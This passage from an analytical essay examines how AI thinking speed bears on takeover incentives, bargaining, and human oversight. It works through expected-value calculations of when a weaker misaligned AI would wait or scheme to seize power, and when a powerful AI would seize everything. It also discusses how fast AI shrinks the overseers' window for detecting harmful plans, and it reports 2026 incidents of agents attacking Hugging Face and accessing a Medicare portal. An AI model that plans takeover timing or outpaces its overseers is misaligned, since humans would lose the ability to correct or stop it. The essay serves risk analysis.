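He argues that the classic arguments for AI risk mostly assume an AI powerful enough to take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can almost ignore the consequences of failure, but it also has little reason to wait. Yampolskiy's patient AI is too weak to be confident of success now, so the consequences of failure and the benign alternative matter much more to it.

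Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure −50, leaving aside any dislike of the means. Acting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. An attempt in ten years is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, or about 57 after allowing for a 2% annual hazard. If those were the only choices, the AI should wait. But it should accept a peaceful future worth 60 to it if one were available. A strong dislike of deceiving or harming people would make both attempts less attractive.

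An AI could pursue an unusual goal in many peaceful ways, such as trading its work for things it wants, asking for legal rights, or trying to persuade people that its goal is worthwhile. Some of these bring results quickly, and a persuasive essay may keep influencing people after its author is gone. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon therefore has a reason to act early, but not necessarily to seize power. It could also aim for a small share of the world's resources, as people do when they earn money and buy property.

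An AI's goal determines whether a small share of the world's resources would satisfy it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, and values each one equally, would give up 1% of the world's resources for a 2% chance of controlling them all. *Scheming AIs* suggests that with a goal like this, scheming may look best to the AI even if its chance of success is quite low. An AI that got most of what it wanted from the first 1% would have little reason to risk losing it for a chance at more.

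In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett says he is less worried about takeover than many people are, partly because even a very powerful AI might lose less by trading with people than by taking over the world violently. This argument is less reassuring if people eventually have almost nothing to offer, or if the AI fears they might use what little they still control against it.

Buck (2025), in *Linkpost*, suggests that AIs too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over may lack other good options, so a deal with people could benefit both sides. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that an AI capable enough to help people build safe superintelligence would prefer a fair reward for its work to its chance of taking over. People would have to check that work to reward it fairly, and the commenter isn't optimistic about any existing proposal for doing so.

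## Bargaining and cooperation between minds of different speeds

A deal between people and an AI is worth making only if each side expects the other to keep it. Courts may not help, because they might not recognise the AI as a party or might be unable to enforce a ruling against a powerful one. But two parties who expect to deal again have a reason to keep their word even without courts, since whoever cheats loses the gains from later deals. The strength of that reason depends on how soon the later deals will come and how much each party cares about them.

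### When is cheating worth it?

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. At each meeting, two parties choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and neither knows what the other will choose. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single meeting, a party gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that they will go on meeting indefinitely, and that each will cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat for ever. Let δ be the discount factor from one meeting to the next. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

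3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A cheat gains 2 today and loses 2 at every later meeting, so all the later meetings together must matter at least as much as this one.

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the "folk theorem" always holds for two players who discount the future. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some outcomes are very lopsided, and two patient players who expect each other to cheat can keep cheating forever.

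If a party discounts at a rate r per clock year and meetings are τ clock years apart, its discount factor from one meeting to the next is δ = e^(−rτ). At 10% per clock year, δ stays above 0.5 as long as meetings are no more than 6.9 clock years apart, whatever the party's speed of thought. But if a mind at s = 1,000 discounts at 10% per subjective year, the limit is 6.9 subjective years, or about 2.5 clock days.

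Suppose this mind meets a human once a week, and the human discounts at 10% per clock year. The human's weekly discount factor is 0.998 and the fast mind's is 0.15. The human would cooperate for the sake of next week's gains, but the fast mind would cheat, and a human who knew this would not cooperate either. Meeting every day would solve the problem by raising the fast mind's discount factor between meetings to 0.76. Each meeting would deal with a seventh as much business, but the gain from cheating and the later losses would shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold would still be 0.5. Alternatively, the fast mind could pause between meetings, so that no subjective time passed for it.

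### Being patient and meeting often

Halving the discount rate has the same effect on δ as halving the time between meetings. But greater patience and more frequent meetings have different effects when the parties can't see each other's actions exactly.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which each partner's action is fixed, and a shorter wait for information about what happened. The three changes are equivalent if the partners observe each other perfectly. If they observe each other imperfectly, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce them when the interest rate is small.

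Faster information can do harm by causing more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each meeting is a joint project with the payoffs given above. A project goes badly 10% of the time when both partners cooperate and 40% of the time when one of them cheats. The partners can't tell cheating from bad luck, so to deter cheating they must suspend cooperation after any bad result. Cheating gains a partner an extra 2 but makes a suspension 30 percentage points more likely, so a suspension must reduce that partner's total payoff by about 6.7. Honest partners still face a suspension after 10% of their projects, so they each lose an average of 0.67 per project and get 2.33 instead of 3.

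Now suppose that they learn the results only after every second project, and suspend cooperation only if both projects went badly. This happens 1% of the time if both partners are honest, and 4% of the time if one of them cheats once. To deter cheating, a suspension has to make each partner lose about 67. But suspensions are so rare between honest partners that each loses an average of only 0.67 per pair of projects, or 0.33 per project, and keeps 2.67. They do better because one threat now deters cheating on two projects. The threat works only on very patient partners, since the suspension has to last about forty projects instead of five.

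Being free to change course quickly causes a similar problem. Two research partners might make a breakthrough once a month on average if both work hard, and once every two months if one shirks. The chance of a day without a breakthrough is 97% if both work hard and 98% if one shirks, so one such day is almost no evidence of shirking. A year without a breakthrough is about 400 times as likely if one partner shirks throughout as if both work hard. A partner who has to choose how hard to work for a year at a time therefore risks being found out, while one who chooses every morning can take a day off almost without risk, and has the same temptation the next morning.

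Two emulations at s = 1,000 could change their behaviour a thousand times as often as two people. If evidence of how each has behaved arrives at the pace of the outside world, as harvests and sales figures do, they will have a thousandth as much of it for each decision. They might then cooperate better if each agreed to run a fixed program for a month at a time and look at the results only at the end. But if each leaves a complete record of its actions that the other can check, they can observe each other perfectly, and interacting more often helps cooperation as much as being more patient does.

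### Dividing the gains

Parties that trust each other still have to agree on how to divide what they gain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model that Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. Either may refuse the other's offer and make a counter-offer after a delay, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both are rational, both dislike delay, and each knows the other's preferences.

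Binmore and Rubinstein's version has the same delay after every refusal. A formula for parties who reply at different speeds is a derivation from the model, not a result in the survey. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two parties' discount rates per clock year, and let d₁ and d₂ be the clock time each needs to prepare a counter-offer. Let x be the share that the first party gets when it makes the offer, and y the share that the second party gets when it makes the offer. Each party offers the other just enough that refusing would bring no gain:

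1 − x = e^(−r₂d₂) × y

1 − y = e^(−r₁d₁) × x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − e^(−r₂d₂)) / (1 − e^(−r₁d₁ − r₂d₂))

When the delays are short, this is close to

x = r₂d₂ / (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂)

If the delays are equal, they cancel, leaving r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the limit given in the survey. In the table, the first party is a human who discounts at 10% per clock year and takes an hour to reply.

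| Second party | Its discount rate per clock year | Its time to reply | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 10% | 1 hour | 50% |
| Replies a thousand times faster | 10% | 3.6 seconds | 0.1% |
| Discounts a thousand times faster | 10,000% | 1 hour | 99.9% |
| Does both | 10,000% | 3.6 seconds | 50% |

A fast mind may therefore take nearly everything, get almost nothing or split the sum equally, depending on how it discounts and how quickly it replies. A party that refuses an offer waits only until its own counter-offer is ready, and the other party will accept that counter-offer. A mind that replies in 3.6 seconds and discounts by clock time loses almost nothing by refusing, so the human has to offer it nearly the whole sum. If it discounts by subjective time instead, it loses as much in those 3.6 seconds as the human loses in an hour, and neither has an advantage.

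In the model, the fast mind's impatience during the human's hour of thinking makes no difference, because the fast mind knows exactly what the human will accept and offers that, so it never has to wait. At s = 1,000, that hour would be about six weeks of thinking for the fast mind. Real bargainers are often unsure about each other and have their offers refused. A fast mind that hated waiting might then accept a worse deal to avoid another six subjective weeks, unless it could pause until the answer came.

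The human may also be able to reply sooner by letting a computer program negotiate under fixed instructions. The program can answer in seconds, and the human's own speed of thought stops mattering as long as the instructions are good. In this model, a fast mind's advantage is therefore greatest when the slow party considers every offer in person.

Bargainers may also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, treat this risk separately from dislike of delay. Its effect on minds of different speeds depends on what triggers a collapse. If each refused offer has the same chance of ending the talks, perhaps because it gives offence, refusing is equally risky for both parties. When this risk is small but still matters far more to them than delay, they split the sum about equally. If instead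 outside events might end the talks at any moment, the risk grows with clock time, so the party that replies faster faces less risk with each refusal and gets the larger share.

A slow party can protect itself by finding another buyer. In the survey, an alternative deal matters only if it is worth more to a party than what it would get by bargaining. That party then gets the value of the alternative, and the other gets the rest. A human who could sell elsewhere for 40% of the sum would therefore get 40%, even from an opponent who could otherwise have kept 99.9%.

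The model may also have no single answer for very fast bargainers. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two parties have to divide a dollar into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor of more than 0.99 between offers, any division can be an equilibrium, because refusing an offer costs less than a cent. They think this is rarely a problem in practice, because people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than short delays. Fast minds may be an exception. By the same reasoning, if two emulations discount at 10% per clock year and have a million dollars to divide into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium once they reply within about three seconds. At s = 1,000, that still gives each of them more than fifty subjective minutes to think. Adding a third party can have a similar effect at any speed, because any three-way division can then be an equilibrium if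 the discount factor is at least 0.5.

### Would an all-powerful AI leave people anything?

A powerful enough AI wouldn't need to bargain, because it could take what it wanted. Patience can make a hostile AI wait for a better chance to seize power, but once it has power, patience might restrain it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce. They can't punish it or escape it. It can take all their zinc at once, or tax them and leave enough that they still find it worthwhile to produce more.

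Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything, T what it gets from the tax in each period, and L what it can get in each later period after it has ruined people's incentive to produce. S is larger than T, and T is larger than L. If δ is the AI's discount factor per period, taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δL/(1 − δ)

or, rearranged,

δ(S − L) ≥ S − T

With invented values of S = 100, T = 30 and L = 5, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If a period is one clock year, this means the AI's discount rate must be no more than about 31% a year.

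Thompson expects such an AI to be patient enough because it can be backed up and so has no natural lifespan. He thinks that having most of its existence ahead of it will compel it to give the future more weight than a human would. But δ measures how much the AI cares about the next period's zinc, and an endless life removes only the discounting that comes from the risk of death. A well-backed-up AI that expects a rival to seize its zinc mines next year still has good reason to take everything now.

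The length of a period also matters, because mining zinc takes clock time and each period has to be long enough for people to produce more. An AI that discounts at 1% per subjective year will tax people if it runs at human speed, but will take everything if it runs more than about 31 times as fast as they do.

The argument depends even more on whether the AI continues to need human labour. Thompson argues that it might, even if it were better than people at everything. Its computing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft than for running mines, in which case it would gain by leaving the mining to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But people need land, energy and food. If the AI could use the same land and energy to run machines that produced more zinc than the tax brought in, it would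 gain by replacing the people.

In the model, replacing people with machines raises L, because the AI no longer depends on human incentives after it has taken everything. If L rises from 5 to 20 in the example, the highest discount rate at which the AI will spare people falls from 31% to about 13% a year. At L = 29, it is 1.4%. Once L reaches 30, the AI will not spare people, however patient it is. Above 30, the AI gains in every future period by replacing people, so a more patient AI is willing to give up more now to start sooner.

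Thompson considers an AI that doesn't need anything people produce. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and that people might pay it to do less harm. They could only do so if they had something it wanted. His argument also doesn't cover an AI that has no use for people's labour but wants their land.

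He also describes an AI that gets only one chance to deal with people, and so has no reason to preserve their future output. People could protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing worth stealing. To get more zinc, the AI would have to pay in advance. If trading is worth E to it and ignoring people is worth I, it will pay if its discount factor over the time people need to produce the zinc is at least I/E. If E is 50 and I is 40, which are invented values, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. If production takes a year, the AI's discount rate must then be no more than about 22% a year. The model ends when people deliver the zinc, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI takes back its payment afterwards, which a real AI strong enough to steal the zinc might well be able to do.

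Even where patience protects people in these models, it may not give them a good life. Thompson accepts that the AI that taxes people could also enslave them, and would look after them only to the extent that this made them more productive.

### Lending between fast and slow minds

People might do better by lending to fast minds. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that fast emulations would end up in debt to slow minds, which would be more willing to lend at interest rates set by clock time. The fast emulations could afford the interest because they would earn more. Biological humans, unable to compete with them intellectually, would live on the payments.

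A difference in speed gives minds a reason to lend to each other if they discount by subjective time. At a discount rate of 1% per subjective year, a human gains by lending at anything above 1% per clock year, while an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed gains by borrowing at anything below 1,000% per clock year. Any rate in between benefits both. But if both discount at 1% per clock year, the difference in speed gives neither of them a reason to lend or borrow.

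The interest rate also depends on what other investments earn. If the emulation economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, and investments grow at the same pace, they earn about 830% per clock year, compounded continuously. An emulation that discounts at 1% per subjective year will then prefer saving to borrowing unless its speed s exceeds about 830. It would borrow at Hanson's typical speed of 1,000, but emulations only slightly slower, below about 830, would lend and compete with humans for the same borrowers.

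Another commenter doubted that minds of very different speeds would lend to each other directly. A slow lender couldn't keep track of which borrowers were reliable, and a fast borrower wouldn't have the patience for a slow lender's deliberations. The commenter suggested layers of lenders passing money between speed zones. For example, a human might lend to a bank run at s = 10, which lends to one at s = 100, which lends to emulations at s = 1,000. Each lender would then have to watch borrowers only ten times as fast as itself. The human would still have to trust the first bank, and a failure further along the chain could cause that bank to fail too.

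A borrower who wants another loan next month has a reason to repay this one. But for an emulation running at s = 1,000, next month is 83 subjective years away. If the emulation discounts the future at 1% per subjective year, its discount factor between loans is about 0.43, which is too low to prevent cheating in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The lender could ask for weekly repayments, or for security such as ownership of the processors the emulation runs on.

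### Would fast minds honour old investments?

Hanson thinks that ordinary people could become rich by investing early in the emulation economy. In an online discussion of one of his talks, a critic asked how these investors would get their money out. If emulations live through 500 subjective years in a clock month, then an investor who waits two weeks is relying on them to keep a promise that, in subjective time, is older than the United States. After a year, the promise would be older than recorded history. The critic thought that poor emulations would feel justified in taking fortunes from humans who had merely been lucky, and that humans would think too slowly to object.

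Defenders of the investments replied that emulations would have no more reason to unite against human investors than right-handed people have to rob left-handed ones. Many emulations would have savings of their own and so would oppose confiscation, as would those who managed funds for humans. Humans might be rich compared with a single emulation but own so little of the economy that taking all their wealth would hardly benefit anyone. This last reply is weaker if a small group of emulations could keep everything it took.

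The two sides also disagreed about the historical record. Benjamin Franklin left money in 1790 that trustees invested and paid out two centuries later. But others who tried something similar had their money wasted, and most of the old Islamic charitable endowments (waqfs) eventually disappeared. Russian insurance policies from before 1917 and Iranian pensions from before 1979 are also discouraging examples.

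These cases cannot show whether the risk of confiscation depends on clock time or subjective time, because everyone involved thought at human speed. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5% a year, an invented figure, fairly optimistic by historical standards. If this is per clock year, an investment among emulations at s = 1,000 has a 99.5% chance of surviving until next year. If it is per subjective year, the chance is about 0.7%. Some causes of revolutions, such as failed harvests and the movement of armies, would not speed up with the emulations. Others would, including the spread of grievances, the forming of alliances and the replacement of one generation of officials by the next. Later officials may also have different values from those who made the original promise.

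A human might still want to invest under the worse assumption. If the money doubles every month, it grows about 4,100-fold in a year, so even with a 0.7% chance of survival the average result is about 28 times the original sum. But nearly all investors would lose everything, and a few would become very rich. Someone who withdrew the money after one month would have about a 66% chance of doubling it. Investors who need the money to live on would therefore do better to withdraw some of it every few days and spend it on things that emulations have little reason to take.

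## How much time overseers have

An AI's overseers sleep, hold meetings and wait for lawyers to reply, all of which take the same amount of clock time however fast the AI thinks. The *oversight window* is therefore measured in clock time. It runs from the first sign of trouble that an overseer could detect to the point after which nobody can undo the harm.

Neither an AI's thinking speed nor the length of its plans is enough to determine how much time overseers have to stop it. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do leaves us a thousandth of the time only if it has nothing to do but think. A plan that spans decades doesn't necessarily give us decades, because its length depends on when its last results will arrive, which may be long after anyone could have stopped the AI. A woman planting oaks may look 150 years ahead and still finish planting this winter. Similarly, an AI with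 a plan for 2080 might take the one irreversible step next week and spend the next fifty years on the rest. It might also have reasons to delay that step, but a delay helps overseers only if there is something for them to detect in the meantime.

### Thinking time and the time the world takes

Suppose that a harmful plan needs a certain amount of thinking, and that the world then needs some clock time to respond, because parts have to arrive, concrete has to set or people are slow to change their minds. If the thinking comes first and the waiting afterwards,

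time to harm = thinking time / s + time the world takes

where thinking time is subjective and the other two are in clock time. With invented figures of 30 days for each part, an AI at human speed needs 60 days. At s = 1,000 the thinking takes only 43 minutes, but the world still takes 30 days, so the total is 30 days and 43 minutes. A thousandfold speed-up has halved the time to harm. It has also given the AI 82 subjective years in which to think while it waits.

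The last column of the table shows an action wholly inside computers, for which the world needs only a minute.

| Speed ratio | Time to harm if the world takes 30 days | Thinking the AI can do in those 30 days | Time to harm if the world takes one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days and 1 minute |
| 10 | 33 days | 300 days | 3 days and 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 30 days and 43 minutes | 82 years | 44 minutes |
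| 1,000,000 | 30 days and 3 seconds | 82,000 years | 63 seconds |

At s = 1,000, the figure of "a thousandth of the time" is nearly right for work done inside computers, but it is too low by a factor of 500 in the slower case.

The oversight window starts only when there is something to detect, so it can be shorter than the time to harm. If the AI gives no sign of its plan until it acts, overseers have 30 days in the slower case, whatever the AI's speed. If they can read the AI's reasoning and would recognise the plan on the first day, they have 60 days at human speed but barely more than 30 at s = 1,000. The benefit of reading an AI's reasoning therefore shrinks as the AI speeds up, unless another fast machine does the reading.

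An opponent may fit 82 years of thinking into the overseers' 30-day window and use them to work out how the overseers will respond. It may also use those years to look for a quicker plan. If it finds one that takes three days to carry out instead of 30, the window itself shrinks to a tenth. How likely this is depends on the task. No amount of thought makes concrete set at once, but there may be a plan that doesn't need concrete. Overseers can also lengthen the time a plan takes. If a bank holds every large transfer for 48 hours, fast thinking can't shorten that delay, though the opponent may find a way to move money without the bank.

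The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting don't overlap. If the AI can do all its thinking while the parts are in the post, the time to harm is 30 days even if it thinks at human speed, and thinking faster saves no time.

### What can still speed up

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) examines which processes could become much faster and which are already close to physical limits. Sandberg starts from the premise that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. We notice a speed-up only because some things happen sooner relative to others.

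Computing has the most room to get faster. Ordinary matter starts to break apart if its molecules switch more than about 10¹⁵ times a second, and Sandberg put the computers of 2018 about five orders of magnitude below such limits. Better algorithms can help as much as better hardware.

Communication can hardly get any faster, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. In optical fibre they travel at about 70% of that speed, so a message to the other side of the Earth and the reply take about a fifth of a second in total. That is roughly three subjective minutes at s = 1,000 and more than two subjective days at s = 1,000,000. A very fast mind spread over several continents would therefore have trouble coordinating its own parts. Engineers can still increase bandwidth, the amount of data sent per second, but this doesn't shorten the delay before a message starts to arrive.

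Sensors and machinery also limit a fast mind. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures a second catches a thousandth of the light in each, so its pictures are dim and noisy. Many large machines respond more slowly the bigger they are. If a crane takes a minute to turn, an AI at s = 1,000 waits almost 17 subjective hours for it. Sandberg concluded that fast computing favours small systems surrounded by strong signals over large ones that deal with weak and uncertain signals.

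He also expected slow information to limit decisions more often than slow computing would. An AI that wants to know whether customers trust it must either act on a guess or wait to see how they behave. Overseers face the same limit. They can find the internal faults of fast software quickly, but faults that appear only when it deals with people or the environment, as in a trial with real customers, take about as long to find as they ever did.

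### When control is slower than the thing controlled

Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a process and those who control it a "cybernetic gap". One of his examples is steering a boat, where late reactions make it sway from side to side. Delay alone can cause this. Suppose a boat is 10 degrees off course, and each minute the helmsman turns it by whatever error the compass shows. If the compass is up to date, the first correction is enough. If its reading is a minute old, the helmsman corrects an error that is no longer there, and the boat's error goes 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on for ever. If the reading is two minutes old, the swings keep growing, whereas with no steering at all the error would stay at 10 degrees.

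Only the overseer's speed relative to the process matters. If a boat and its compass both become ten times slower, the same swings take ten times as long. An organisation can therefore lose control of a process it has managed well for years if somebody speeds the process up, even if the organisation gets no worse at its job.

Some faults also grow while overseers are deciding what to do. If the number of accounts affected by an error doubles every day, an overseer who takes a week to react finds 128 times as many affected as at the start. If faster hardware makes the number double every hour, the overseer has to react within seven hours to limit the growth to the same factor.

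Sandberg compares this with an empire, which can't hold a province if rebels can dig in before news of the rebellion reaches the capital and an army arrives. Emperors therefore let local governors act on their own authority, and organisations still keep faster layers beneath their slow ones. His more recent example is missile flight times. A missile takes about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Everyone in these examples thinks at human speed, and distance and travel speed determine whether they can respond in time.

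People can act within a very short window if they decide beforehand what to do. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and a car's airbag control unit decides whether to deploy the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after specified events. Sandberg relates these prepared responses to Bostrom's categories of slow, medium and fast AI take-offs. In a medium take-off, people would have no time for careful deliberation but could still carry out plans they had already made.

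A prepared response works only for the kind of trouble that someone foresaw. Sandberg warns that circuit-breakers may let through anything their designers didn't describe, and so create a false sense of security. Acting before anyone has checked the facts can also be dangerous. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped, because traders who stopped to check would have been too late. Automatic responses are most attractive where false alarms do little harm. Stopping a train for ten minutes by mistake is a nuisance, but mistakenly switching off an AI that manages a hospital's ventilators could kill people.

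The alternative is to slow the process down. Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general but can impose speed limits in particular places, such as delays on stock exchanges. Competition works against such limits when the fastest firm takes most of the profit, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to faster ones.

### Institutions at their usual pace

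*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to whole societies. In its thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 take place in ten years. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

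If people's thoughts and institutions had sped up as well, the same history would have happened sooner. The essay predicts that technology will speed up without them, and compares the result to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The essay bases this expectation on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of research AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort equals human effort, total effort would therefore grow very quickly, and by the essay's estimate this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

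The 25-fold figure mostly reflects how many copies could run, and extra copies help less when each discovery depends on the one before. The essay also assumes that the trends continue until AI matches human researchers. It allows for uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If so, overseers would have the least time in fields where research depends little on physical experiments.

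Faster progress might make crises more frequent without making them much shorter, so the missile crisis may be a misleading example. It lasted 13 days partly because ships take days to cross the Atlantic, and more research per year doesn't by itself make ships faster. More frequent crises would call for a different remedy than shorter ones. A regulator who needs six months to assess each new technology can handle one a year. Ten a year would take five years' work every year, which a larger staff could do by running the assessments in parallel. Hiring more people helps much less when someone has to make a single decision in 20 minutes.

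Institutional timetables are hard to adjust. If technology advances ten times as fast, a government elected for four years will see as much change in one term as used to take 40 years. The essay accepts that AI advisers could help a great deal, but expects human brains and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. It therefore recommends settling some questions early, such as who may own resources in space.

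A recent outside review of an AI company took twelve weeks from its start to the publication of its findings. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, the models improved as much in twelve weeks as they would have in about 16 to 36 weeks at the old pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, so at least part of what METR was examining changed during the review.

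In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Without that evidence, readers can't check the reviewers' conclusions, however much time they have.

### Two incidents by the calendar

Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long detection and reporting take. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

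The agents' speed doesn't explain why tracing the attack took about a week. People working at the same pace would still have needed that long if the agents had been a thousand times faster and had finished within minutes on 13 July. The agents' speed did affect whether the answer came during the attack or after it. If the attack had consisted entirely of thinking and the agents had thought at a tenth of the speed, it would have lasted up to a month, and OpenAI might have traced it while it was still going on.

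The delay was longer in the other incident. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and the government received the report on 10 September, 84 days later. The delay would have been about the same whether the access took a second or an hour, because people spent nearly all of that time noticing what had happened, working out what it meant and telling the government.

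The two dates don't show how much of the twelve weeks passed before anyone noticed. Which remedy would help depends on this, because better monitoring would shorten the time before discovery, while a legal duty to report within three days of discovery would shorten only the time after it.

Delays of this length would matter even at a modest speed ratio. At s = 5, a mind that worked throughout the 84 days would have done almost fourteen months of thinking. Two incidents are a small sample, and a biased one because it leaves out incidents that nobody has detected yet, so typical delays could be longer.

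### How long agents work between checks

Overseers can't respond to what an AI agent does until they check on it, so it would help to know how long agents work between human checks. Developers' figures are close to this but don't measure it directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

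These hours measure human work, so we have to convert them to the agent's running time. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a six-hour task in an hour and a half. The factor of four is illustrative, but it is in line with METR's "several times faster". Nobody would need to step in during that time, but a supervisor might check every ten minutes or go home and check the next morning. The agents that failed might have stopped after five minutes or carried on for hours.

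The type of task also matters. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A week-long training run takes a week to monitor however fast the agent thinks, even if a person would spend only a few hours looking at the results. An agent might therefore go much longer between checks on such a task than the estimate of human work suggests.

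Actual running times can fall as models improve. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also scored higher, at 72.6% against 65.7%. If a supervisor checked once an hour, every 75-minute task would include at least one check, but about a third of 40-minute tasks would start and finish between checks. The supervisor would have to check almost twice as often to see as much of the work as before.

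Overseers may not save time when an AI needs fewer checks. METR points out that an AI which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. In METR's own evaluations, about 1,000 test runs should in theory take around a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks down, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated.

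### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR's task horizon measures the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take skilled people. Because it is given in hours, it is easy to mistake for a measure of overseers' time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% task horizon of at least 16 hours. METR would therefore expect the model to succeed at least half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people 16 hours.

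Like any task horizon, the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs or how far ahead it plans. At five times human speed, the model would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours. The figure also doesn't mean that overseers have 16 hours' warning before the model does something harmful, because the tasks don't measure how soon a sign of trouble appears or how soon the harm becomes permanent.

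The number is also imprecise. METR warns that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the estimate is only a lower bound. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Results also vary greatly with the type of work. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

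The doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time alone is therefore not enough to determine the date by which overseers must be ready.

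METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when the models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research. OpenAI's figures partly support him, since its agents finished fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October. But the tasks, and possibly the models, were different from those behind METR's 16-hour figure.

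Overseers can still learn something from task horizon about how large a job an AI might finish before anyone looks. A 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold for that purpose. A firm that wants to delegate important work may need 98% or more, as METR notes. Someone worried about a harmful act that needs to succeed only once should care about much lower rates. An AI with a 10% chance of success at each of twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

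In practice, repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. When METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks near its task horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest. Each failed attempt also gives overseers another chance to notice what the AI is trying to do.

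## Value drift: change per year of what?

An overseer who learns what an AI wants also needs to know how long it will keep wanting it. People commonly make two conflicting claims about this. One is that a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do will go through a thousand years' worth of value drift in one year. The other is that a digital mind that never dies will keep its values for ever, because software doesn't age.

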